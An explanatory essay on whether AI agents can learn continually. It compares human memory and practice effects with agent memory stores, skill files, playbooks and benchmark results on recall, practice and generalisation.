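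*What are the real problems of continual learning?* accepts that people have different learning systems but points out that their timescales overlap, so time does not cleanly separate them. Changes in the connections between neurons can last milliseconds or a lifetime, and episodic memory can work over less than a minute or over many years. A language model has a much sharper break between its context, which changes with every word, and its fixed weights. The essay calls this boundary artificial and suggests that it may need to be removed.

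### Matching human memory to the parts of an AI system

Several writers have matched human memory to AI components anyway. *Real AGI* pairs working memory with the context window, episodic memory with a searchable store of text, and both semantic memory and habits with changes to the weights. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design, in which a long-term store would collect experiences quickly and the system would occasionally use them to train the core model, much as the hippocampus is thought to train the cortex.

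| Human memory | Nearest AI component | What they have in common | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Context window | Holds what is in use now | The window can hold whole books |
| Episodic memory | Saved records that the harness retrieves | Keeps an event after one exposure | Saving a record does not lead to any change in the weights |
| Semantic memory | Weights | General knowledge built up from many examples | The weights normally stay fixed after release |
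| Skills and habits | Weights, and partly skill files | Shape how the system does a task | A skill file is text that the model must read |

The difference between working memory and a context window is smaller than it looks from their capacities, which are a handful of items and up to millions of tokens. *Real AGI* argues that the real limit on both is how much the system can usefully retrieve. People reading a text can seem to have almost unlimited working memory, perhaps because the items differ so much in meaning that readers rarely confuse them with one another.

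The more important difference between a context window and human working memory is that the window also serves some of the functions of episodic memory. Dorovatas and colleagues cite research that likens in-context learning to episodic memory. An agent that kept six months of messages in its window could pass a test of factual memory that no person could pass with working memory alone.

Skill files match the research on human memory least well. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) point out in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. In a later study, amnesic patients learning to handle unfamiliar tools also improved only if someone explained the tool again each day. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that a skill combines knowledge of what to do with precision that comes from practice. H.M. gained some of the precision but could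 not keep the knowledge.

A skill file supplies the other half. It works like the instructions that H.M. needed each morning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. An agent with a frozen model and good notes is in this respect closer to the Parkinson's patients, who remembered their training but did not learn the game. A frozen model with no saved files does not improve even in the way H.M. did.

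How well written instructions can replace practice depends on the job. Mirror drawing takes a steady hand, which nobody can acquire from a page of advice. Reconciling accounts mostly requires knowing which items to compare, and a released model already reads and calculates fluently, so written instructions may supply most of what it lacks. Instructions may also carry over to new formats better than human habits do. Squire describes severely amnesic patients who slowly learned a task by trial and error, and whose performance collapsed when researchers changed its format. A model can at least read an instruction and work out how it applies to a new format.

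### Preferences and delayed results

The human evidence strongly supports one distinction in the five-way division, between factual memory and skill acquisition. It gives some support to treating consolidation separately, since H.M. kept old general knowledge after he had largely lost the ability to add to it. But complementary learning systems theory describes consolidation as the transfer of information between two systems, so consolidation has no store of its own that could be damaged.

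No single memory system underlies preference updating, because people can know that something is unpleasant without reacting to it, or react without knowing why. *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* (Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) describes a patient with damage to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotional learning. The patient could say which sights and sounds came with a stimulus that normally triggers a bodily reaction, but never developed that reaction to the sights and sounds themselves. A patient with damage to the hippocampus developed the reaction but could not say which sights and sounds had come with the stimulus.

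However, these are a person's own likes and fears, and an agent has to learn somebody else's. An accountant could remember as a fact that the manager asked for a one-page report, which uses declarative memory. The accountant could also gradually start writing shorter reports after seeing many pages deleted, which is closer to habit.

Learning from results comes nearer to having its own machinery. Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into the striatum when a reward arrives. Squire reports that they respond strongly to an unexpected reward and not at all to one that the animal fully predicted. In the simplest model, the signal is the difference between the two:

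$$\delta = r - V$$

Here $r$ is the reward received and $V$ is the reward expected. But Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*, note that both the fast hippocampal system and the slow cortical one send signals to the striatum.

A surprise also doesn't solve the problem of credit assignment. An accountant who hears the auditor's finding would go back through the books, recall how the firm had treated its repairs and reason from that. This takes declarative memory and general knowledge of accounting, as well as a signal that something went wrong.

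## Can deployed systems remember new facts?

With a frozen model, the invoice agent relies on a series of fairly ordinary software steps in the harness to remember the packaging supplier's new terms in June, and each of these steps can fail.

### From a message to an answer

Mem0, a company that sells memory software for agents, has published its design in detail. The paper *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the supplier's message would pass through these steps.

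1. The harness gives a language model the latest pair of messages, the ten before them and a summary of the whole conversation. The model writes down any facts worth keeping, such as "the packaging supplier now allows 30 days".
2. The harness converts this fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the harness can find the ten stored memories closest to the new one.
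3. The model compares the new fact with those ten memories. It can add the fact, update an old memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or leave everything as it was. Here it should delete the memory of 45-day terms.
4. The harness saves the fact in a database, with the embedding as its index entry.
5. When an invoice arrives in June, the harness converts the request into an embedding $u$ and compares it with the embedding $v_i$ of each memory. The usual score is the product $u \cdot v_i$, which is higher for closer meanings. The harness takes the $k$ memories with the highest scores, a method known as top-k retrieval.
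6. The harness copies those memories into the context window, where the model reads them along with the request.

Mem0 has since changed the third step. According to Mem0's *Why Memory Evaluation Matters*, the software now adds facts without overwriting or deleting any. It also records when each event happened and whether it is still going on. The search combines embeddings with matches on keywords, names and dates, and typically fetches the top 200 memories, which total just under 7,000 tokens.

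A project notes file such as CLAUDE.md is much simpler. Claude Code loads the whole file at the start of each session, so nothing has to search it for a fact. People or the agent itself can edit it. But the file has to stay short. It could easily hold a list of forty suppliers' terms, but not six months of correspondence with them. Somebody also has to decide what belongs in it and remove what is no longer true.

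### Memory in ChatGPT

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since launching it in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version kept a list of saved memories and relied on strong cues, such as a user typing "remember". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. The 2026 version extends this process and revises memories as time passes.

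ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and can often see which chat or file contributed to an answer. They can also limit a project's memory to that project, or open a temporary chat that creates no memories. Removing a fact can take several steps, because deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

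ChatGPT's new memory system is clearly better than the last one, at least on OpenAI's own tests. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Accuracy over long periods rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The tests check whether answers use a remembered fact correctly, which is harder than repeating it. The new system still fails about one time in six on factual recall and one time in four on accuracy over long periods.

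### What the benchmarks measure

Developers most often report scores on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM, which all contain questions about long conversations. Three newer benchmarks are more demanding. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests what a system has learned about particular websites from records of an agent's work there. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) contains tasks that agents can do correctly only if they use something a user mentioned earlier. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires answers that no single record contains.

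| Benchmark | Length of history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | About 26,000 tokens | 92.5% (Mem0) |
| LongMemEval | About 115,000 tokens | 94.4% (Mem0) |
| BEAM | 1 million or 10 million tokens | 64.1% or 48.6% (Mem0) |
| LongMemEval-V2 | 25 million or 115 million tokens | 72.5% (best system) |
| DolphinBench | About 500,000 tokens of user messages | 70.7% (best system) |
| MemDerive | About 470 records per scenario | 30–48% (four memory systems) |

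The Mem0 scores in the first three rows come from the company itself (Mem0, 2026). Its previous software scored 71.4% on LoCoMo and 67.8% on LongMemEval. Recall is nearly perfect when the answer lies in one conversation. Mem0 gets about 98% on LongMemEval questions of that kind.

Scores on LoCoMo have little room left to improve. Rathi and colleagues cite an audit that found the answer key was wrong for 99 of the benchmark's 1,540 ordinary questions, so a perfect system would score only about 94%. The auditors also found that one automatic grader accepted about 63% of deliberately wrong but on-topic answers. A difference of two or three points between products scoring near 94% therefore means very little.

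The questions are also easier than real work because most depend on only one or two earlier sessions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham et al., 2026) found that at most two sessions were needed for 94% of questions in LoCoMo and 85% in LongMemEval. The histories are short too. Mem0 retrieves 7,000 tokens for a LoCoMo question, which is more than a quarter of the average conversation but less than a thousandth of a ten-million-token history in BEAM. This difference in length probably explains much of the drop in scores from LoCoMo to BEAM, since a long history contains many near matches for any question.

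*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this sort are also limited because they score answers, whereas an agent has to act. An agent told to post an update in the team's channel has to realize that it needs to look up which messaging platform the team uses, while a question about the platform would make that obvious. DolphinBench uses instructions of this kind in 600 tasks drawn from the simulated work of a chief executive, an engineer and a product manager. Rathi and colleagues kept a task only if an agent succeeded twice with the relevant messages and failed twice without them.

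The choice of model mattered more in DolphinBench than the choice of memory software. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna scored 65.7% with its harness's built-in memory and 70.7% with Mem0. With Mem0 and a different model, MiniMax M3, it scored only 47.8%. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 scored 26.3% with its built-in memory. There are two reasons to be careful with this ranking. Rathi and colleagues work at Mem0. They also used GPT-5.6-Luna to check that the tasks were possible and removed any it could not do even when given the facts, which gave that model an advantage over the others.

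### How facts get lost

Sometimes the harness never saves the fact, or saves only part of it. Chhikara and colleagues had the early 2025 version of ChatGPT write memories from the LoCoMo conversations and told it to include dates, but most of the memories had none. Given all the memories at once, the model answered 21.7% of the questions about time correctly, while Mem0 answered 55.5% correctly. Searching the memories can't recover a date they don't contain, which is a good reason to keep the original messages too.

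More often, the fact is in the database and the search misses it. *EvalMem* (2026) traced the errors of seven memory systems on LoCoMo. Retrieval faults contributed to wrong answers on 22.1% of all questions, compared with 7.7% for storage faults and 6.5% for mistakes the model made despite having the right evidence. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, but the three types of error ranked in the same order on two other benchmarks. An agent may also not search when it should. In one DolphinBench task, the chief executive mentions in January that they still go to Blue Bottle, a coffee chain, if they are out early enough. Later they say that they are out early and ask the agent to order a small latte. An agent that doesn't look for a preference can order from the wrong café.

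Facts also go out of date without anyone saying so. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and later asks for a takeaway that is still open. With a stale memory, ChatGPT lists places in Singapore. The user never said that the trip had ended, so a harness that only extracts facts from messages has no new fact to replace the old one.

Uddin and colleagues measured how often this kind of thing happens over simulated histories of a week, a month and a quarter. Their score for each answer is

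$$\max\bigl(0,\; p - \lambda(1 - q)\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, $q$ is the share of the outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, and $\lambda$ is the proportion of the grading criteria that concern outdated facts. Across six memory systems, the average penalty for outdated facts grew from 18.2 points out of 300 after a week to 29.5 after a quarter. On simple remembering tasks, the system that did best after a week fell from 71.8 to 40.8 out of 100. All six ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the levels are probably too pessimistic for late 2026. The growth in the penalty is more worrying, because a store that keeps everything will contain more outdated facts every month.

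Keeping everything also creates conflicts. If Mem0's current software stored the packaging supplier's terms in January and again in February, a search in June could return both records, and the model would have to work out which applies. Mem0 acknowledges the problem and says questions about changed facts are the hardest LongMemEval category for its design, at 93.6%. The older design would have deleted the 45-day record, preventing the conflict but leaving the agent unable to explain why it paid a January invoice after 45 days. Keeping both records with dates seems better for accounts, provided the model checks the dates.

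Finally, a system may hold every fact it needs and still fail to combine them. Gao and colleagues give the example of Vera, an employee based in the fictional country of Corvia. The question is how many of her 2026 business trips are abroad. Some records list her three trips and the hotels booked for them, and others give the country each city is in. In July someone cancels a foreign hotel and books one in a Corvian city instead, so the answer drops from three to two, although the new record mentions only hotels. Answering the question requires nine of the eleven records even in this shortened example. The full version requires 44, and the only records that contain the word "abroad" are irrelevant remarks.

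On questions like these, the four memory systems scored lower than plain keyword search over the original records, which scored 58.3%. The same model scored 79.8% when it could read the whole history and 96.0% when it received only the records it needed, so it could usually do the reasoning. In most failures, the system could give the missing intermediate fact when asked for it directly, but had not looked it up for the larger question. Splitting the question into parts and retrieving records for each one raised scores by up to 30 points. Errors are harder to fix this way when one change follows from another. The systems updated their answers 82.4% of the time when a new record stated the changed fact, but 41.1% of the time when the change had to be inferred from other records.

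### A limit on search by embeddings

Some failures of search may come from embeddings themselves. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that embeddings of a given length can return only so many different combinations of documents. Suppose there are $n$ documents, each with an embedding of $d$ numbers scaled to length 1, and a search should return exactly $k$ of them. To be reliable, the search must score every relevant document above every irrelevant one by some margin, written $2\gamma$. If this is to be possible for every set of $k$ documents, then

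$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d.$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. Each set needs its own query embedding, and the margin forces those embeddings to be at least a certain distance apart. Only a limited number of points can be that far apart in a space of $d$ dimensions, just as only so many oranges fit in a crate.

With $\gamma = 0.1$, embeddings need at least 3,296 numbers to pick out any 1,000 documents from a million, and the largest that researchers commonly use have about 4,096. By the same formula, the invoice agent needs embeddings of at least 69 numbers to pick out any thirty disputes from 3,000 invoices. Real embeddings need more than the minimum, but the invoice agent's requirement is still well below 4,096.

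Weller and colleagues also ran a practical test, and its results are harder to dismiss. They wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and asked questions such as who likes apples, each with two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct descriptions into their top 100 results. The models also could not solve a version with only 46 descriptions, although embeddings of 12 numbers are enough for it in principle. The theorem therefore cannot fully explain these failures, and current models must also be making poor use of the numbers in their embeddings.

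Other kinds of search avoid this weakness but have their own. Keyword search was almost perfect on the original questions, but lost nearly 90% of its score on the small version when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 descriptions at once and answered all 1,000 questions correctly, but no model can read a firm's whole archive for every question. A practical compromise is to let an agent search the files, open some and follow up on what it finds. In LongMemEval-V2, a standard coding agent doing this scored 69.3%, compared with 48.5% for the best conventional retrieval method. The agent took about three minutes per question, while the conventional method took a fraction of a second.

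### One user, a team and a firm

For a single user, these tools have closed most of the gap in factual memory. An assistant can usually recall something the user said plainly, even months later, and the user can correct its mistakes. The invoice agent would very probably pass the basic test of recalling the packaging supplier's 30-day terms in a new session. The remaining problems mostly involve facts that change without anyone telling the assistant, and facts that matter to a task but that nobody mentions.

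Memory in deployed systems works less well for a team than for a single user. A shared notes file works well for a few dozen facts that everyone may see, and any member can correct it. But much of what an experienced colleague knows about a workplace is harder to save. In LongMemEval-V2, the best system answered about 80% of the questions about what particular pages contain, but fewer than half of those about recurring local problems and how to avoid them. A team's memory must also keep some people's information from others. Mem0 notes that a benchmark with one simulated user cannot detect a leak from one person's memory into another's answers, so high scores on such tests are not evidence that a product is safe to share.

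The gap is widest for a firm, whose records are far longer than a context window and whose questions often depend on dozens of those records. On the ten-million-token version of BEAM, Mem0 scores less than half the marks, and it is weakest on the order of events and on questions that span several sessions. However, a firm can keep most of its facts in its other systems instead of an agent's memory. Its accounting system already has a field for each supplier's payment terms, and changing that field replaces the old value for everyone. An agent that looks there will pay the packaging supplier on time without remembering the February message, as long as somebody, possibly the agent itself, has updated the field. The agent then needs its own memory mainly for what the firm's systems leave out, such as a supplier's promise on the phone to replace a damaged delivery.

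## Do AI agents get better and faster with practice?

Remembering suppliers' terms does not make the invoice agent any quicker at its monthly reconciliation. People get quicker at nearly everything they practise.

### Practice in people

In 1981 the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom collected results from tasks as different as reading upside-down text, rolling cigars and justifying proofs in geometry. In each case the time people needed fell along a similar curve, now known as the power law of practice:

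$$T(N) = T(1) \times N^{-b}$$

Here $T(N)$ is the time for the $N$th attempt, and $b$ sets how steeply the time falls. With $b = 0.3$, a task that takes 60 minutes at first takes about 49 minutes on the second attempt, 30 on the tenth and 15 on the hundredth. Every tenfold increase in the number of attempts halves the time, so the next halving would take another 900 attempts.

The curve's shape may come partly from averaging many people's results. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort reexamined the results of individual learners and found that an exponential curve usually fitted them better than a power law. On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, so a person gets close to their best fairly soon. An average over many such people can look like a power law, because fast learners produce the early improvement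 and slow learners the late improvement. On either curve, people keep getting faster for many attempts without further instruction.

Practice also makes a task need less attention, which psychologists call automatization. In John Anderson's 1982 explanation, a learner starts by holding stated rules in mind and working through them one at a time. Practice then compiles the rules into a procedure by merging steps that always follow one another and building in the necessary facts, so the learner no longer has to recall the rules.

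Gordon Logan proposed in 1988 that people instead remember particular cases. Each attempt leaves a memory of the problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, the person starts to work it out while retrieving all those memories at once, and uses whichever answer comes first. The more memories there are, the sooner the first answer tends to come. If retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution with shape $c$, the fastest of $N$ memories takes on average $N^{-1/c}$ times as long to retrieve as a single one, which is the power law with $b = 1/c$.

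Practice should make people faster at new problems of the same kind if they have compiled a procedure, but not if they have only stored answers. In experiments with alphabet arithmetic, where A + 2 = C, practice helped much less with letters that people had not practised, as Logan predicted. Other skills carry over better, and most skills probably involve both procedures and stored answers.

### How an agent practises with frozen weights

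The simplest method is reflection, in which the model reads the record of its last attempt and writes a lesson for the next one. An agent can also save working code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, wrote a short program for each new skill, kept the programs that worked and reused them in later ones.

Skill files are now the usual format in commercial products. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude, Cursor and Codex all support the same open standard for them.

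*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called ACE, which collects lessons in a growing "playbook". ACE gives a model three roles: Generator, Reflector and Curator. If the invoice agent used ACE, one loop might go like this.

1. The Generator reconciles a supplier's account with the current playbook in its context window. The totals differ, and it finds after a long search that the supplier billed one order in two parts. It also marks which playbook entries helped and which misled it.
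2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt, including any error messages, and works out a lesson: check for part-deliveries before comparing totals. It can refine the lesson several times.
3. The Curator turns the lesson into one or more short entries. Each has an identifying number and two counters, for how often the entry has helped and how often it has done harm.
4. An ordinary program adds the new entries to the playbook and updates the counters on old ones. No model rewrites the whole text.
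5. The program compares the entries' embeddings and removes near-duplicates, either after each update or when the playbook outgrows the context window.
6. The Generator starts the next account with the revised playbook.

The fourth step prevents a failure that Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed in an earlier method, which had a model rewrite all its notes after every task. At one point the notes held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. Repeated rewriting also ruined the lessons in the puzzle experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

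On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, file and other apps, ACE raised the average score of an agent running DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% when the Reflector was not given the correct answers, because the agent got feedback on whether its code had run. Without such feedback, practice can make an agent worse. The same model's accuracy at labelling terms in financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had to judge its own work as it went along. An occasional bad lesson does less harm. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues made the Reflector write a deliberately harmful lesson after every fifth attempt, ACE still scored higher than the model without a playbook.

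An agent can also lose a written skill when it learns the next one, even though its weights stay fixed. In *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model learn to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that kept everything in a single prompt and rewrote it at each stage lost 25.1 points on finance after the biology stage. Liu and colleagues cut the loss to 1.6 points by splitting the prompt into separate functions and accepting a revision only if the function still worked on its earlier examples. ACE's small edits and separate entries should give some of the same protection, but ACE does not test new entries against old tasks.

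### Writing a skill from one example

SkillLearnBench has 100 cases across 20 kinds of task, such as filling in court forms and translating programs from Python to Scala. A model is given one example of a task and writes skill files for it. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses the files on that example and several variants. Six models wrote skills in four ways, and the table averages over the six models. Its last column divides tokens per attempt by the share of cases solved.

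| Source of the skill | Cases solved | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per solved case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10.2% | 727,000 | 7.1 million |
| Model, before any attempt | 30.4% | 461,000 | 1.5 million |
| Model, revised after its own attempt | 31.1% | 390,000 | 1.3 million |
| Model, revised with a teacher's hints | 27.5% | 528,000 | 1.9 million |
| Model, following Anthropic's skill-writing routine | 27.3% | 406,000 | 1.5 million |
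| People | 74.5% | 590,000 | 0.8 million |

Skills clearly help, but practice adds surprisingly little. A model that wrote its instructions before trying the task scored only 0.7 points lower than one that revised them after an attempt, and that difference is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The attempt reduced token use by about 15%, which suggests that practice made the agent faster but not better. Even the gain in speed is uncertain, because an agent that confidently makes a mistake also finishes early.

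More rounds of practice helped only when the agent received new information. When Zhong and colleagues extended practice on office tasks to four rounds, accuracy rose after the agent first revised its own skills, then fell sharply. When the agent also received hints from a teacher with access to the human-written skills, accuracy rose steadily through the fourth round.

Skills also made the agent worse at some tasks. It solved 40% of the travel-planning cases with no skill, but only 3% with skills that models had revised after an attempt. Some skills were too specific. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to write a skill for finding earthquakes on a given tectonic plate, it hard-coded the Pacific plate's name, so the skill failed on other plates.

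Zhong and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill file, so comparing results with and without one probably overstates how much skill files help. Comparing model-written skills with human-written ones is more informative. Even with the best combination of model and method, model-written skills produced only about 45% of the improvement that human-written skills did.

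### Twenty rounds of chess

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer practice by having frozen models play chess, Go and Hex over 20 rounds of learning. An agent began each game with an empty context window but kept the tools, notes and skill files it had saved. After each round, the same model studied the training games and revised those files. In the harder version of chess, each round had 16 training games against Stockfish, a strong chess program set to play below full strength, and 12 test games that the model could not study.

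Claude Fable 5 raised its score in the test games from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% in the last five rounds, counting a draw as half a win. Claude Opus 5 went from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from almost zero to 36.9%. Several other models barely improved, and a few got worse. The best models usually gained less against stronger opponents, but in Hex GPT-5.6 Sol gained more against them.

Singh and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the improvement it gets for a given cost of learning:

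$$P = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}$$

$S_0$ and $S_T$ are the agent's scores before learning and after $T$ rounds, and $C_T$ is the cost of the training games and revisions. The main results measure the gain per dollar up to the point where a fitted curve has made 90% of its rise. Across the three games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Claude Opus 5 gained 233. Claude Fable 5 ended up strongest but gained only 57 points per $1,000. A buyer who compared only final scores would miss this difference in learning costs.

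The weakest learners mostly did not use the files they had saved. GPT-5.6 Luna used none of its files for about 98% of its relevant chess moves, while the four models that used their files most consistently went without them for only 2–6%. Using the files was not enough on its own, because those four models still ended with very different scores and made most of their remaining mistakes while using a relevant file.

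These agents kept improving for longer than the ones in SkillLearnBench, and better feedback is a likely reason. In chess, a full-strength Stockfish graded every move after each training game, so the agents didn't have to rely on their own judgment of how they had played. Agents doing office work rarely get feedback that good. Singh and colleagues also point out that they did not separate the effect of experience from that of extra computation. A model given the same amount of computation but no games to study might have written a decent chess program anyway.

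Improvement levelled off even with rich feedback. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000 over 40 rounds, but 90% of the rise in the fitted curve came by round 11. The other five models showed no reliable improvement.

### The first attempt at an unfamiliar game

Practice matters less to an agent that learns most of what it needs on the first attempt. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests this kind of learning with small turn-based games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores about $(h/a)^2$ on that level. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%.

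In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a slightly earlier model than GPT-6.2, used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. AI no longer needs far more trial and error than people to learn something new, at least in small games with fixed rules.

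In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% at the same effort setting when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning from turn to turn. On the games it solved both ways, across all settings, it used 49% fewer tokens with its reasoning preserved. The notes evidently left out something useful even within a single game. This matters for learning from practice because an agent mostly has to rely on notes when it meets the same kind of task a month later.

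### Is any of this automatization?

An agent with a skill file has to find, read and follow the file every time, while a person who has practiced a task until it is automatic no longer needs the instructions. Suppose the invoice agent uses 60,000 tokens on its first reconciliation, then writes a skill file of 3,000 tokens that cuts the work to 30,000. The second reconciliation uses 33,000 tokens, including those spent reading the file, and so does the hundredth, unless the agent improves the file.

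| Attempt | Person, with $b = 0.3$ | Agent with an unchanged skill file |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% of the first time | 100% of the first cost |
| 2nd | 81% | 55% |
| 8th | 54% | 55% |
| 100th | 25% | 55% |

The agent improves more than the person at first, but the person overtakes it at the eighth attempt. Training the skill into the weights would save the tokens the agent uses for reading, but it might not reduce the rest of the work.

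On AppWorld, ACE made the agent better but hardly any faster, and more than doubled the number of tokens it read per task. Without a playbook, the agent made about 15.2 calls to the model per task and read about 172,000 tokens. With the playbook, it made 14.7 calls and read 366,000 tokens, because every call included the playbook again. Practising on 90 tasks also took 39 million input tokens, as many as the agent without a playbook would read in about 230 tasks. Later methods learn more efficiently, and *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports learning 13.6 times faster than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

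Zhang, Hu and colleagues reply that a long playbook need not cost much, because providers store text that a model reads repeatedly and charge less for it. In their test with GPT-5.1, this cut input costs by 83%. The reply is fair on price, but an agent without a playbook would also get the discount on much of what it reads, so the result does not show that practice made the work cheaper. SkillLearnBench is better evidence of a saving, because its short skill files reduced token use by a quarter to a half.

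It is harder to tell whether the saving stops after the first use. Zhong and colleagues compare agents with and without a skill, Singh and colleagues plot scores against the cost of learning, and ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes when it first meets a task. To plot a practice curve, researchers would need to record the steps, tokens and time an agent takes for its first, tenth and hundredth account reconciliation, with accounts of equal difficulty and a steady success rate.

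Saved skills also lack the persistence of habits. People find it hard not to use an automatic skill, and a fluent reader, for example, can't look at a word without reading it. GPT-5.5 used its saved chess files for nearly every relevant move in rounds 2 to 8 but for at most half from round 9 on, although the files had not changed. In another run, its notes repeatedly included an instruction to load its move-picking program immediately, but it still spent its first steps listing and reading files.

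The best case for automatization comes from programs that agents write for themselves. A program carries out its steps without the model reasoning through them, much like Anderson's compiled procedure. In its first chess games, GPT-5.6 Sol chose each move itself. By round 18, it started a chess engine it had written and let the engine choose every move. The same agent built something like Logan's stored cases. After losing a game because of a bad queen move, it added the move and the exact position to a list of moves to avoid. Two rounds later, the same position came up again and the engine played a different move. As Logan's account would predict, the entry helps only when that position comes up.

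Agents can automatize skills this way, but they don't yet do it much outside games. In SkillLearnBench, at least 98.9% of the skills that models wrote with each method contained only instructions, while a third of the human-written ones included scripts. Models can write scripts, so the difference may be due to prompting or training.

Programs can also be as rigid as human habits. In one NetHack game, GPT-5.6 Sol's route planner treated an open door as a wall. The agent concluded that the level was sealed and finished with 119 points. Claude Opus 5.5's program got stuck in the same place, but the agent noticed, went through the door another way and scored 15,718. Having more code doesn't guarantee a higher score either. At that stage, Claude Opus 5 had three times as much code as Claude Opus 5.5, but its average score was about a fifth as high.

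The invoice agent could let a script match the routine entries and examine the rest itself. Each time it understood another kind of mismatch, such as a part-delivery or a credit note, it could add a rule to the script, so that each reconciliation took a little less work. It would meet the common mismatches first, so later rules would save less work. Newell and Rosenbloom explained their curve in much the same way. They thought people learn a task in chunks, and that later chunks take longer to become useful because the situations they fit come up less often.

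## Can a system turn many experiences into lasting general knowledge?

The invoice agent's thirty disputes together show that orders arriving in two deliveries tend to cause trouble, though no single dispute is enough to show this. An experienced accountant would notice the pattern and then check such orders without opening an old file. That requires both working out the rule from the cases and remembering it well enough to apply it without looking it up. A system can do either one alone. For example, an agent might work out the rule and save it in a notes file, but it would still have to read the file to use the rule. Someone could also train a model on the finished rule, so that the model remembers it without having worked it out from cases.

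### Compaction and offline revision

The most common way to condense experience is compaction. When a session's text is about to fill the context window, the harness has the model write a summary and replaces the old text with it. Claude Code does this in long sessions, and Patel complained in 2025 that its summaries left out the reasons for earlier decisions. Repeated compaction makes such losses worse because each new summary also condenses the previous one. If each round keeps 90% of the details, only about a third are left after ten rounds. Compaction is also meant to keep one job going, so a good summary describes the state of that job rather than what many jobs have in common.

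An offline pass is better suited to finding general lessons because it runs between sessions, when nobody is waiting for an answer, and can compare records from many sessions. ChatGPT's background "dreaming" is the most widely used example, and Claude Cowork and Codex also have memory routines. However, OpenAI's tests of dreaming measured whether ChatGPT used remembered facts correctly, not whether it found rules that no chat had stated.

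In the puzzle experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, repeated rewriting ruined GPT-5.4's lessons. An offline pass should therefore write new notes from the raw records each time instead of revising its old notes.

Even a perfect note has no effect unless the harness loads it at the right moment. Training the lesson into the weights would remove that requirement but create other problems.

### How training on new material does damage

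Large networks forget for the same reason as the small one that predicted payment terms. Each weight serves many purposes, so a change that helps with one can harm the others.

Learning a new task can damage a network's earlier abilities less than test scores suggest. Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that several studies found much of the information about an earlier task still present in a network's inner layers after its performance on that task had collapsed. Most of the damage was in the last layers, which turn that information into an answer, and retraining them restored the old ability fairly easily.

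The standard remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, much as replay is thought to do in the brain. This works, but the set of old examples grows as the system learns more. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that it is hard to choose which examples to reuse because current models go through many rounds of training.

Training can also harm a network's ability to learn later tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is easy to see in a common type of unit, whose output is

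$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b).$$

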